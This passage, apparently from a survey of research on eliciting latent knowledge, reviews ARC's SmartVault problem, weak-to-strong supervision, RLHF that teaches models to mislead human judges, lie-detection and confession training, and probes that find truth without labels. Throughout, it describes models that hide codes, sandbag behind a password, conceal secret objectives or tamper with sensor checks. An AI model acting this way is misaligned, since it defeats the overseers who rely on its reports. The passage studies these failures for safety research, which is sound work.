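But a dishonest reporter can vary its answers at random. Suppose a person who watched the video would give a 70% chance that the diamond is safe, 20% that it is a replica and 10% that the footage is fake. The reporter could convert an arbitrary part of the predictor's activations into a number from 0 to 99, then answer "safe" for 0 to 69, "replica" for 70 to 89 and "fake footage" for 90 to 99. Its answers would depend on the predictor's state but give the owner no information about the diamond. The Alignment Research Center describes this as using the state as a "random seed", the number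 that starts a computer's random-number generator.

The largest group of prizewinners wanted the reporter's answers to help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's activations. Random answers would help much less. A reporter could still hide a code in its choice of words, so several entrants restricted it to a few possible answers and required them to be consistent. Even then, it could hide the code in answers about facts that nothing else depends on. For example, if nobody can tell what is happening on the dark side of the moon, the reporter can give whichever answer fits its code. If tampering is possible but invisible, the answer about tampering could also become part of the code.

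Sam Marks proposed penalising sudden changes in the answers. A thief might take one second to raise a screen in front of the camera, then half a second on the next attempt, and so on, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same, so an honest reporter describes them in almost the same way, but the human simulator reports the theft on the ninth and denies it on the tenth. But to apply the penalty, developers have to measure how similar two situations are, and the predictor's activations can be a poor measure of that. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its state but reverses the meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also change suddenly.

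Another group of winners proposed compressing the predictor's state, keeping what a reporter needs to answer questions and discarding what it needs to reconstruct the video. A human simulator, which answers as a person watching the video would, can't work without the video. But the compressor might simulate the person itself and store only her conclusions. The Alignment Research Center isn't sure that this simulation is computationally feasible, and agrees that the proposal makes dishonesty harder.

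It gave similar replies to proposals that let the reporter see only a few activations, since a few may be enough for the reporter to work out what a person will believe. Abram Demski suggested altering the predictor's state until the reporter changes one answer, then checking that its other answers change sensibly. But a dishonest reporter could treat a certain alteration as a signal to say what a person would expect in the imagined situation.

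The proposal most relevant to unfamiliar formats was to train a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and to update the reporter each time. Only the *change* in the reporter would count towards its complexity. This solves the problem in the 50-level example because each new level requires 20,000 more bits for the honest reporter, while switching to simulation requires 1,000,000, so staying honest is the smaller change however many levels there are. The Alignment Research Center connects the proposal with a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because only small updates are needed.

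Honest answers may be harder to learn if a predictor acquires a new way of predicting that did not grow out of the old one. A Game of Life predictor that tracks cells might start to track gliders, the small patterns that drift across the grid, in a separate part of the network. This part would have little influence on the forecasts at first, but an honest reporter would immediately need a complete translation of it. If that translation took more than a million bits, and a simulator of how a human would answer took only a million, adding the simulator would be simpler. The reporter might then be honest about whatever the predictor represents in the old way and dishonest about the rest. Something a little like this happened in the network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add, which developed a method based on rotation around a circle while it still relied on memorised sums.

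### Critics of the worst-case method

Nearly all these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is simpler or faster than translating the predictor. The breaker doesn't have to show that this is true of any real network.

Many machine-learning researchers told Christiano and colleagues they were sceptical of theoretical work on alignment because it gets too little feedback and is only tenuously connected to real risks. Christiano and colleagues share many of these concerns, but reply that counterexamples are a form of feedback and that they can examine many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. They can also study problems that existing models are too weak to exhibit.

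This is a good reason to use the method to discard ideas quickly. To know what to expect in practice, developers would also need evidence of how the difficulty of translation compares with that of simulation as real networks become more capable. A penalty that fails in the worst case may work very well if translation stays easy.

In 2021, Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. His co-authors had different views. After the prize, the Alignment Research Center was pleased with the quality of the submissions and found some ideas and counterexamples new to it. But most entrants had explored approaches it had already considered, and their proposals converged more than it had expected. This convergence is some evidence that few obvious approaches were left to try, though a two-month contest can't show that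 no solution exists.

### Recognising a correct translation

Even if training produced a direct translator, the developers would need to recognise it. Christiano and colleagues compare this task to interpreting the code of a simulation that runs our universe, given to us by the aliens who wrote it. People might need tens of thousands of years to discover the rules from inside the simulation, but with the code they might work out within a few years which parts correspond to familiar things. The right correspondence might then seem obvious.

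Research on neural networks gives some reason for doubt. Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to name the recipient. One possible algorithm records whether the first or second person named was the giver, then names the other. To test this, researchers look for the record in the model's activations and replace it with the record from a sentence where the first person named was the giver. If the model now answers "Kristi", as the algorithm would, the test succeeds.

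A model may spread the record over many neurons. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges the activations so that the record has a place of its own. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this function can be as complicated as one likes, any network can pass the test for any algorithm. They make five assumptions:

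- it is possible to number the inputs one by one, as with finite strings of text;
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
- in every layer, some activations lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the activations contain enough information to identify the input, so the map can calculate what the algorithm would have recorded. It can also select activations that produce the required output. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, so its success is not evidence of how the network works.

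The assumptions are fairly mild, though Sutter and colleagues acknowledge settings where some of them fail. Their experiments suggest that the problem is real. Language models with random parameters couldn't do the task at all, but with a flexible map they got a perfect score on the test about names. A model with 410 million parameters started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training.

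One reply is that such a map overfits, and that a correct one should also work in new cases. Sutter and colleagues found support for this when a map they tested did badly on names missing from its training data. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, place the problem in an older philosophical debate about what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. If almost any mapping from physical states to computational ones is acceptable, the claim that a system carries out a particular computation becomes trivial. They recommend judging mappings by how they bear on generalisation and prediction.

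Another reply is to allow only linear maps, which are too simple to compute much themselves. In the experiment with names, linear maps came close to a perfect score only when the model had finished training, which is encouraging. But networks may store some information in forms that linear maps miss, and a linear map can also seem to find information that isn't there.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. Nothing in the model reads this neuron, so it has no effect. The model also has a separate direction that makes the next verb singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two into a single direction. Swapping values along this direction between a sentence about a man and one about a woman also pushes the verb towards the plural, as if the model used gender to choose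 "is" or "are". Sutter and colleagues found false features of this kind in real language models, on tasks involving grammar and two-digit addition.

Passing the test is still useful evidence, because a correct account has to pass it. But *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm does not show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. An owner who wants to read the variable for "diamond" also needs to know where the network represents it.

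The theorem is about alignment maps, so it doesn't apply directly to a reporter. But a reporter can also score well by doing its own work instead of using the predictor's knowledge, as the human simulator does. Testing on new cases helps less here than it did with names. The vault's owner could hold back some thefts that people understand and use them to catch a reporter that had only memorised its training answers, but the human simulator would still pass.

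## What do experiments show about honesty on questions people cannot check?

An experiment can distinguish a human simulator from an honest reporter only if it uses questions that the overseer can't answer but the experimenters can. Researchers can keep the correct answers out of training and use them only for scoring. They can also use a small, weak AI model as the overseer that trains a larger one.

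### A weak model as the overseer

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had weak language models supervise strong ones. All the models belonged to OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the computation used to pretrain them varied by a factor of about ten million. For each task, the researchers did three things:

- They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new questions. Its labels included its mistakes.
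- They trained a large model, the student, on those labels.
- They trained the same large model on correct answers instead, to find the best score it could reach.

They then calculated the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student's score − weak model's score) / (best score − weak model's score).

A student with a PGR of 0 is no better than its overseer, and one with a PGR of 1 does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. For example, AlexNet, an old image classifier, labelled photographs with 56.6% accuracy. A stronger student trained on AlexNet's labels reached 64.2%, and the same student trained on correct labels reached 74.9%. Training on AlexNet's labels produced 7.6 points of the possible 18.3-point improvement, a PGR of about 0.42.

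The main experiments used language models. On 22 tasks that involved judging text, such as answering science questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap when their overseers were weakest, but sometimes more than 40% when student and overseer were closer in size. Students did worst at predicting which ChatGPT responses people prefer, usually recovering about 10%. This is worrying because developers use such predictions to train other models.

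A small change to the training helped a great deal on the language tasks. Burns and colleagues replaced the overseer's label with a mixture:

target = (1 − *α*) × overseer's label + *α* × student's own verdict,

where the verdict is the student's current answer rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the overseer gives a statement an 80% chance of being true and the student leans towards false. With *α* = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, so training now pushes the student towards "false". With the weakest overseer and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. But it did slightly worse than ordinary training for small students, and the version they used relies on knowing roughly what share of the answers should be "true".

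A student can do better than the labels it learns from. Burns and colleagues suggest this is because a strong model already understands the task, so the labels only have to indicate which task it is. Limited data also helps, because with unlimited data the student should learn to reproduce the labels perfectly, mistakes included, and recover nothing. This began to happen in their experiments when the student was much stronger than its overseer. Its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it picked up the overseer's errors. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that peak requires the correct answers.

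Later theoretical work also identifies overtraining as a problem. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's errors and concludes that the main limits come from the weak teacher and the training objective. The teacher has to be reasonably accurate, with confidence that matches its accuracy, and the student must not fit the teacher's labels too closely. For tasks that involve predicting a quantity, the paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree. This result guarantees no improvement for a student that copies its teacher exactly, because the two never disagree.

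*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* interprets the 2023 results as evidence that networks tend to learn simple rules. If the intended task is simpler for the student than reproducing the overseer's mistakes, the student will tend to learn the task. The same paper warns that some mistakes are simple too. For example, if an overseer favors answers that agree with him, the student can easily learn to agree with him.

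### When the overseer is easy to copy

Larger student models copied their overseers' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, even though training rewarded them for copying. This is encouraging for honesty, but the result may not hold when the overseer is a person, because language models are trained extensively to predict what people write and have had little training in predicting a smaller model's judgments. Burns and colleagues say their results may be too optimistic for this reason.

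One experiment tested an extreme case by adding the weak model's verdict to every question, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then copy the weak model by repeating one word. Its average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and with the mixed targets from around 0.8 to 0.046.

Another experiment used overseers that had only some of the features available to the student. The student could therefore reproduce each overseer's mistakes exactly, and it ended up hardly better than its overseer. When those mistakes were replaced with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. This difference between predictable and random errors is very important for the human simulator.

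These experiments help distinguish the two kinds of reporter. A student that is much more accurate than its overseer can't be merely simulating that overseer, so training doesn't always produce an evaluation simulator. But when the researchers made simulation trivially easy, training produced something very close to one. A human overseer probably falls between these two cases. A capable model has learned a lot about people, but to predict what a person will believe about a robbery, it has to work out what she will notice, which is harder than repeating a word from the question.

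These experiments tested only knowledge that humans already have. Many of the language tasks probably resembled text the models had already read, which may have made the answers unusually easy to elicit. This is less of a concern in the image experiment, because the stronger system had learned from photographs without seeing any category names. But anyone could still tell what the photographs showed.

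### From easy questions to hard ones

A weak overseer labels every question and gets some of them wrong. The baseline for the SmartVault instead uses correct labels on easy questions only. Burns and colleagues also tested learning from such labels, which they call easy-to-hard generalisation.

Chess puzzles have difficulty ratings based on how well people solve them. The researchers trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300, then tested them on puzzles rated 2000 or more. The training improved the models' average score, and the benefit often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. But on the hardest puzzles, they did no better than the same models without this training, and sometimes slightly worse.

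Language tasks don't come with difficulty ratings, so the researchers called a question easy if even small models reliably got it right. Adding harder questions to the training data generally improved accuracy, although large models often did well after training on only easy ones. The researchers also used GPT-4 to compare the difficulty of pairs of questions. Training on the easiest 30% or 50% by this measure gave very good preliminary results on the rest. They caution that GPT-4's ratings may have been inaccurate, which would mean the training data included some hard questions. For example, GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, even when the extra text made them easier.

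None of this shows which rule the models learned. A student model trained on easy puzzles could learn to choose the best move or the move a weak player would think best, because on easy puzzles these are usually the same. It might then fail on hard puzzles because it plays like a weak player, or because they require calculation it can't do. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to check whether its wrong moves are the ones weak players choose.

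### Training for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used real human overseers to study whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's answers better or only more convincing. RLHF usually works by training one model to predict how people will judge answers, then training another to get high scores from the first.

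In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. They earned more for judging correctly. The researchers knew the right verdicts because other people had answered the reading questions without a time limit and each programming problem came with about 34 tests.

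After training, the model was correct barely more often, but people approved of its work more often. The last column of the table covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Reward used in training | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Human verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: predicted verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
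| Reading: predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training changed more than the length of the model's answers. Before training, it sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, it made up more plausible evidence and stuck to its position. Its faulty programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so people relied more on their own tests, and the programs often passed all of them. People put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests.

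Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true verdicts. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore probably came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

This is strong evidence that training for approval can reward convincing mistakes. But Wen and colleagues didn't show that the model knew its answers were wrong. It had only about seven billion parameters and may have been making the best case it could for the best answers it had, so we can't say whether it was dishonest. People could also find out the right answers to these questions, and the researchers didn't test whether more capable evaluators, or people with more time, would be harder to fool. In the programming task, the training imitated human approval instead of using it directly. The reward came from two simple tests, which the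 researchers chose because their subjects tended to check programs that way.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* includes a small test in which a similar flaw did less damage. Rewarding a model partly for agreeing with users about simple sums raised the share of wrong sums it accepted only from 47.4% to 47.9%. The model was already very agreeable before this training, so the result doesn't show that other models would be safe.

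Many studies of deception use models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Wen and colleagues tested a method that had detected bad code from one such model with an AUROC of 0.993. AUROC is the probability that the method rates a random bad output as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing would give 0.5. On their own models, the method did little better than guessing. Methods that detect deliberately trained deception may therefore fail to detect misleading answers that arise from ordinary training.

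### Training models to admit deception

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tried to make several of Anthropic's Claude models more honest without using labelled examples from the situations in which the models lied. This restriction makes their work more relevant to the SmartVault, whose owner has no labelled examples of invisible thefts.

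They used five test situations. In one, adapted from MASK, a role gave the model a reason to lie. In another, the model gave wrong answers to questions that it answered correctly when the user didn't seem to have harmful intentions. The other three used models that researchers had specially trained:

- One solved mathematics problems badly unless the prompt contained a password.
- One followed instructions written in a simple cipher, but denied knowing of any secret instruction.
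- One pursued the hidden aim of exploiting quirks in a system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and denied having any such aim.

The most effective training used unrelated conversations. In one, a model instructed to play down car safety problems admits that it has deceptive goals when the user asks. Training on such conversations raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Training on other data, such as code or ordinary web text, had a smaller effect, so the improvement didn't come only from the models losing their ability to lie.

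The combined method got honesty rates near or above 80% in three of the five situations. With the password model, it recovered 58% of the performance that the password would have unlocked. It did worst with the model that had a hidden aim, perhaps partly because a model can pursue an aim without being able to describe it.

The cipher comes closest to separating honest reporting from simulation of the overseer. If the overseer sees only a string of letters that looks meaningless, a reporter that says what the overseer believes would say that it doesn't know what the string means. After the honesty training, the model instead decoded one such string as an instruction to "treat each moment like high drama", although the training conversations contained no ciphers.

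But the cipher just shifts each letter by 19 places in the alphabet, so a puzzle enthusiast could read it in a few minutes. A model that simulated a patient person would give the same answer as an honest model. Researchers had also taught the model to lie by training it to deny a specific fact. A human simulator would instead learn to mislead people by matching their mistaken beliefs, and it might respond quite differently to training on confessions.

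It is also debatable whether some of the wrong answers are lies. Without the password, the mathematics model might believe its wrong answers, or it might make no sense to ask what it believes. Wang and colleagues had the model continue conversations by writing what the user might say next. In these continuations, it conceded that its solution was wrong in 77% of cases where the solution was wrong, but also in 40% of cases where it was right. They consider this and other evidence significant but not conclusive.

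Wang and colleagues also asked models to judge whether their own earlier statements were false. This simple method had an average AUROC of 0.82, and honesty training raised it only to 0.88. It worked fairly well even for models that had learned to lie, since training a model to lie in one context didn't reliably make it defend the lie in another. This is encouraging, but they didn't try hard to build models that lie consistently, and a human simulator would be consistent without any special effort.

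### Admitting mistakes and breaking rules

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) started by training GPT-4.1 on even simpler admissions. The training data contained 770 short conversations about 385 school-level questions, each appearing once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. In each conversation, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied correctly. None of the conversations contained secret goals.

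Next, they gave the model long tasks of 20 to 150 steps, along with a secret objective that it was told not to reveal. While booking flights, for example, it might have to choose American Airlines even when other airlines were much cheaper. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether it had a secret objective. They measured its answers by their F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

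Here, precision is the share of admissions that were true, and recall is the share of secret objectives that the model admitted to. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to one, so it scored 0. The trained model scored 0.98. When asked further questions, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. On three of the four tasks, the trained model did about as well when the researchers supplied an innocent cover story.

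In a variation on the training, Li and colleagues picked very hard questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer, which they took as a sign that the model believed it. They trained one copy to say that the wrong answer was false and another to say that it was true. The first copy, which had learned to tell the truth, mostly failed to reveal its objectives later. The second, which had learned to state the model's apparent belief, did much better, though not quite as well overall as the copy trained on ordinary questions.

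So the training seems to have taught the model something closer to "say what you believe" than "give the approved answer". The result also suggests that developers should choose labels carefully, because when a model knows more than its labellers, labels they believe to be correct can contradict what the model believes. In this experiment, such contradictions removed most of the benefit, even though the model was the one that was wrong.

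The secret objectives were plain English sentences in the model's instructions. The person asking the questions couldn't see them, so the model wasn't simulating what that person believed. But the person could have understood them immediately, so the model might still have reported what anybody who read the whole conversation would believe. A model that did this would fail if the facts were beyond a reader's understanding.

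As a side effect, the training also made the model less likely to follow the system's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them. The rate fell from 72% to 61%. Some of the trained model's honesty may therefore come from a general willingness to ignore instructions such as "keep this confidential", although Li and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause. They also note that it may be harder for a model to report an objective acquired in training than one it can read in its prompt. The trained model admitted to having a secret objective, but it was no less likely to carry it out.

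Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, in *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking extra training so that it would confess to breaking its instructions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes this as an early proof of concept that also covers unintended shortcuts, including when the final output still looks correct. VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* links the problem to reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for a mix of goals such as correctness, style and safety.

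A confession can be useful because the model may know much more than its overseer about how it produced an answer, and the overseer may only need to know where to look. For example, if a model confesses that it skipped a test, a person can run it. But if investigators find every violation in the training data, a model that confesses only to what they would find gets the same score as one that confesses to everything it knows about. The human simulator and the direct translator tie in the same way.

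### Telling the model who is judging it

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* addresses flawed feedback by adding a description of the evaluator, including the evaluator's weaknesses, to each training example. When using the model, developers describe an evaluator better than any in the training data and hope the model will tailor its answers to that evaluator.

One of the paper's two experiments used sums such as 3 + 4 = 8. The model had to say whether the user's answer was right, and its reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, *s*:

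| User's sum | Model calls it wrong | Model calls it right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1 | *s* |
| Right | 0 | the larger of 1 and *s* |

Training used values of *s*, the evaluator's suggestibility, from 0.5 to 1.5. If *s* is 0.5, rejecting a wrong sum gets twice as much reward as accepting it, but if *s* is 1.5, accepting it gets more. If the values are spread evenly and the model isn't told *s*, the average reward is about 1 either way. If the model is told *s*, it can learn to flatter evaluators by accepting wrong sums only when they are suggestible enough to reward it more for doing so.

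After training, the researchers told the model that its evaluator wasn't suggestible at all, a level of suggestibility it hadn't seen in training. It then accepted 21.6% of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions. In six of the nine runs the model learned to follow the descriptions, but in the other three it stayed agreeable. Descriptions assigned at random didn't help.

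The other experiment trained a model on political articles, each labeled with one of four descriptions from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and then asked it to write unbiased articles. An AI judge rated 64.8% of its responses as even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without descriptions. The original model scored 82.0% before this training. The method therefore prevented a little under half of the drop caused by training on the biased articles. The judge was closely related to the model that wrote those articles, which may have affected the ratings.

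Neither experiment involved facts that were hard for people to understand. In the experiment with sums, calculating the reward required the right answer, because a model that rejected a correct sum received no reward. A developer who doesn't know whether the diamond is in the vault can't calculate such a reward.

The idea is still interesting because it trains the model to simulate its evaluator and then changes the evaluator, instead of trying to prevent the simulation. In the vault example, developers could describe people who see one camera feed, then five, then twenty, and finally ask for an answer that would satisfy somebody who knew everything. If the model used its own knowledge to work out what that person would know, its answer would match the direct translator's. But it might instead imagine a very careful person with many cameras, who would still miss a theft that leaves no trace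 on any of them.

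## Can truth be found in the activations without trusted labels?

Training a model to please its overseer changes what it says, but may leave what it has worked out untouched. Some researchers therefore ignore the answers and look for the truth in the activations. Their usual tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

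*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, like the directions in the superposition experiments. Researchers hope that a model's activations for true statements lie towards one end of some direction and those for false statements towards the other, whatever the statements are about. An overseer who found this direction could use it to tell whether the diamond is in the vault without trusting anything the model says.

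Finding this direction normally takes labels. One simple method is to average the activations for statements that people know to be true, average those for statements they know to be false, and use the difference as the direction. But the vault's owner has labels only for thefts that people understand. The owner can't use those labels to tell a probe for the truth from a probe for what a person would believe, just as the owner couldn't use them to tell the direct translator from the human simulator.

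### Consistency instead of labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that uses no labels. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

They took a question such as "Are cats mammals?", added "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and recorded the model's activations for each. They then subtracted the average "Yes" activations from the first group and the average "No" activations from the second, because otherwise the clearest difference between the two would be the last word. Finally, they trained a probe to minimise

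loss = [*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋)]² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²,

where *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the probabilities it gives to the "Yes" and "No" versions. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving everything 50%.

Suppose the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2. The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. The probe's answer is the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, or an 85% chance that cats are mammals. A probe that gave both versions 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25, and one that gave them 1 and 0 would have a loss of 0.

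A probe that gave a true statement 0 and its negation 1 would also have no loss, so the method doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result, which takes some knowledge of the right answers. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could in principle identify the "true" end.

On ten sets of questions, the CCS probes were right 71.2% of the time on average across five models. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and probes trained on the right answers reached 83.7%. The researchers also tested prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. These didn't mislead most of the models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of its CCS probe rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

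### Other features are consistent too

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss can't distinguish a probe for truth from probes for other properties. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters, a probe can assign the "Yes" version a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0 if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so the probe for even letter counts answers "Yes" with complete confidence and is correct only by coincidence.

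A linear probe may not be able to compute the number of letters, so the proof doesn't show that CCS will find such nonsense in practice. What it finds depends on which features are most prominent in the activations. To see how much this matters, Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to film reviews that a model with 70 billion parameters, Chinchilla, had to classify as positive or negative:

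- They ended half the prompts with "Banana" and half with "Shed", at random. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of them separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.
- They added a sentence saying whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive, again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and largely ignored the review.

In another test, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The model had to identify the topic of a text before Alice had said anything about it. Nearly half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would give when the topic was a company, but did well on other topics. Other unsupervised methods mostly kept giving the right answers.

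These results suggest that a probe can pick up what a character believes instead of what the model knows. Farquhar and colleagues admit there are other explanations. In the second test, a probe might detect only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice in the prompt.

In tests, CCS usually agreed with a method that ignores consistency and finds the direction along which the paired activations differ most. This suggests that CCS worked in 2022 mainly because truth happened to be prominent in the activations for those questions.

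Burns had argued that only a few features would behave like beliefs, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues reply that it is useful for a model trained on the internet to represent what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe. A few labelled questions would still rule out most of these features, since one that tracks a superstition, for example, would give wrong answers to questions people can check. They wouldn't rule out a feature that tracks what a careful, well-informed human believes, and that is the one the vault's owner most needs to avoid.

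*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features before looking for truth. It sorts the activations into clusters and subtracts each cluster's average from the activations in it, which largely removes differences such as "Banana" versus "Shed". This should work best on features that split the data into obvious groups.

### Models that know better than they say

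In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models whose answers were sometimes wrong in a known way. They trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned "Bob". On addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he says that 34 + 21 is 65. EleutherAI, the research group behind the work, stresses that Bob always uses the same unreliable method, which sometimes gives the right answer.

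The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. As in the vault, the labels covered only cases that are easy to check. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers predicted the truth with an AUROC of 0.53, while one trained on correct labels for Alice's hard questions reached 0.87. The table shows the share of this gap that other probes recovered.

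| Probe | Questions used in training | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on "yes" and "no" pairs | Alice's easy ones, labelled | 75% |
| Difference between averages | Alice's easy ones, labelled | 69% |
| CCS | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
| CCS | All of them | 15% |

The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79. When both training and test questions included all levels of difficulty, it recovered 89% of the gap.

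Unsupervised methods are useful because they can train on the hard questions themselves, where labels are unavailable, but doing this made CCS much worse. CCS also depended heavily on how prompts were worded. When Mallen and colleagues mixed at least ten styles of prompt for one model, Mistral 7B, the share of the gap that CCS recovered fell from 67% to zero, while the best labelled method fell only from 87% to 83%.

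The results for labelled probes are encouraging. On Alice's questions, the truth and the model's answer are always the same, so a probe could have learned to read either. Probes on the middle layers mostly learned to read the truth, but those on later layers sometimes followed the model's answer, so an overseer has to choose the layer carefully.

But Alice is right about hard questions as well as easy ones. The experiment didn't include a third character who is right about easy questions and wrong about hard ones, as a human overseer would be. The probes matched the truth when it differed from the model's output, but we can't assume they would also match the truth when it differed from an overseer's beliefs.

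### Diamonds in Python

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses a setup closer to the vault example. It tests whether a model that predicts sensor readings can also be used to detect when someone has faked them. One of its four datasets consists of short Python programs in which a "vault" starts out with a diamond. A protector and a robber then run commands, and three checks test the vault's shine, its hardness and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault's contents.

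In one program, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond, which passes one check, and rewrites the other two checks so that they always pass. The robber takes the diamond, and all three checks still pass. The researchers trained a model to predict the checks, then tried to separate faked successes like this one from real ones. They had 5,000 simple programs in which the checks were always right, and 20,000 others for which the detection methods got no correct labels. One in ten of the 20,000 was a faked success.

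In one method, researchers trained a probe to recognise cases where some checks pass and others don't, which probably means that something has interfered with at least one of them. They hoped that successful tampering would look similar inside the model to these failed attempts. On the diamond programs, this method and three others clearly beat simple baselines.

The other datasets were harder. In one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that had a profit target and sometimes planned to fool the auditor instead of making the money. The search for failed tampering worked best there, but it still did much worse than a probe trained on the right answers. A probe trained only on the trusted stories did worse than guessing, because it had learned a feature that tended to predict the wrong answer on the others. No method did much better than the baselines on a dataset of computer functions that passed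 their tests but might still be wrong.

Roger and colleagues consider the diamond programs their least realistic dataset. Looking for failed tampering also requires failures to learn from. A developer might get plenty early in training, when the model's tampering is still clumsy. But if successful tampering works differently, those failures won't help much.

### Letting a model label its own questions

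The most impressive results without labels come from a method that uses the model's predictions instead of its activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation, which searches for a set of labels that make sense together according to the model. It scores a set by

*U* = *α* × (sum of log P(each label | all the other labelled examples)) − (number of contradictions),

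where *α* sets the balance between the two parts.

Suppose the labels say which of 100 arithmetic answers are correct, and the model can predict each label from the other 99 with 90% confidence. The log probabilities then add up to 100 × log 0.9, or about −11. If the labels are random, the model can do no better than 50%, and the total is about −69. The labels would also be easy to predict if every example were marked "true", so the method subtracts points for contradictions, such as accepting two different answers to the same problem.

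The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely, resolves any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, especially early on, so that it doesn't get stuck with a bad start.

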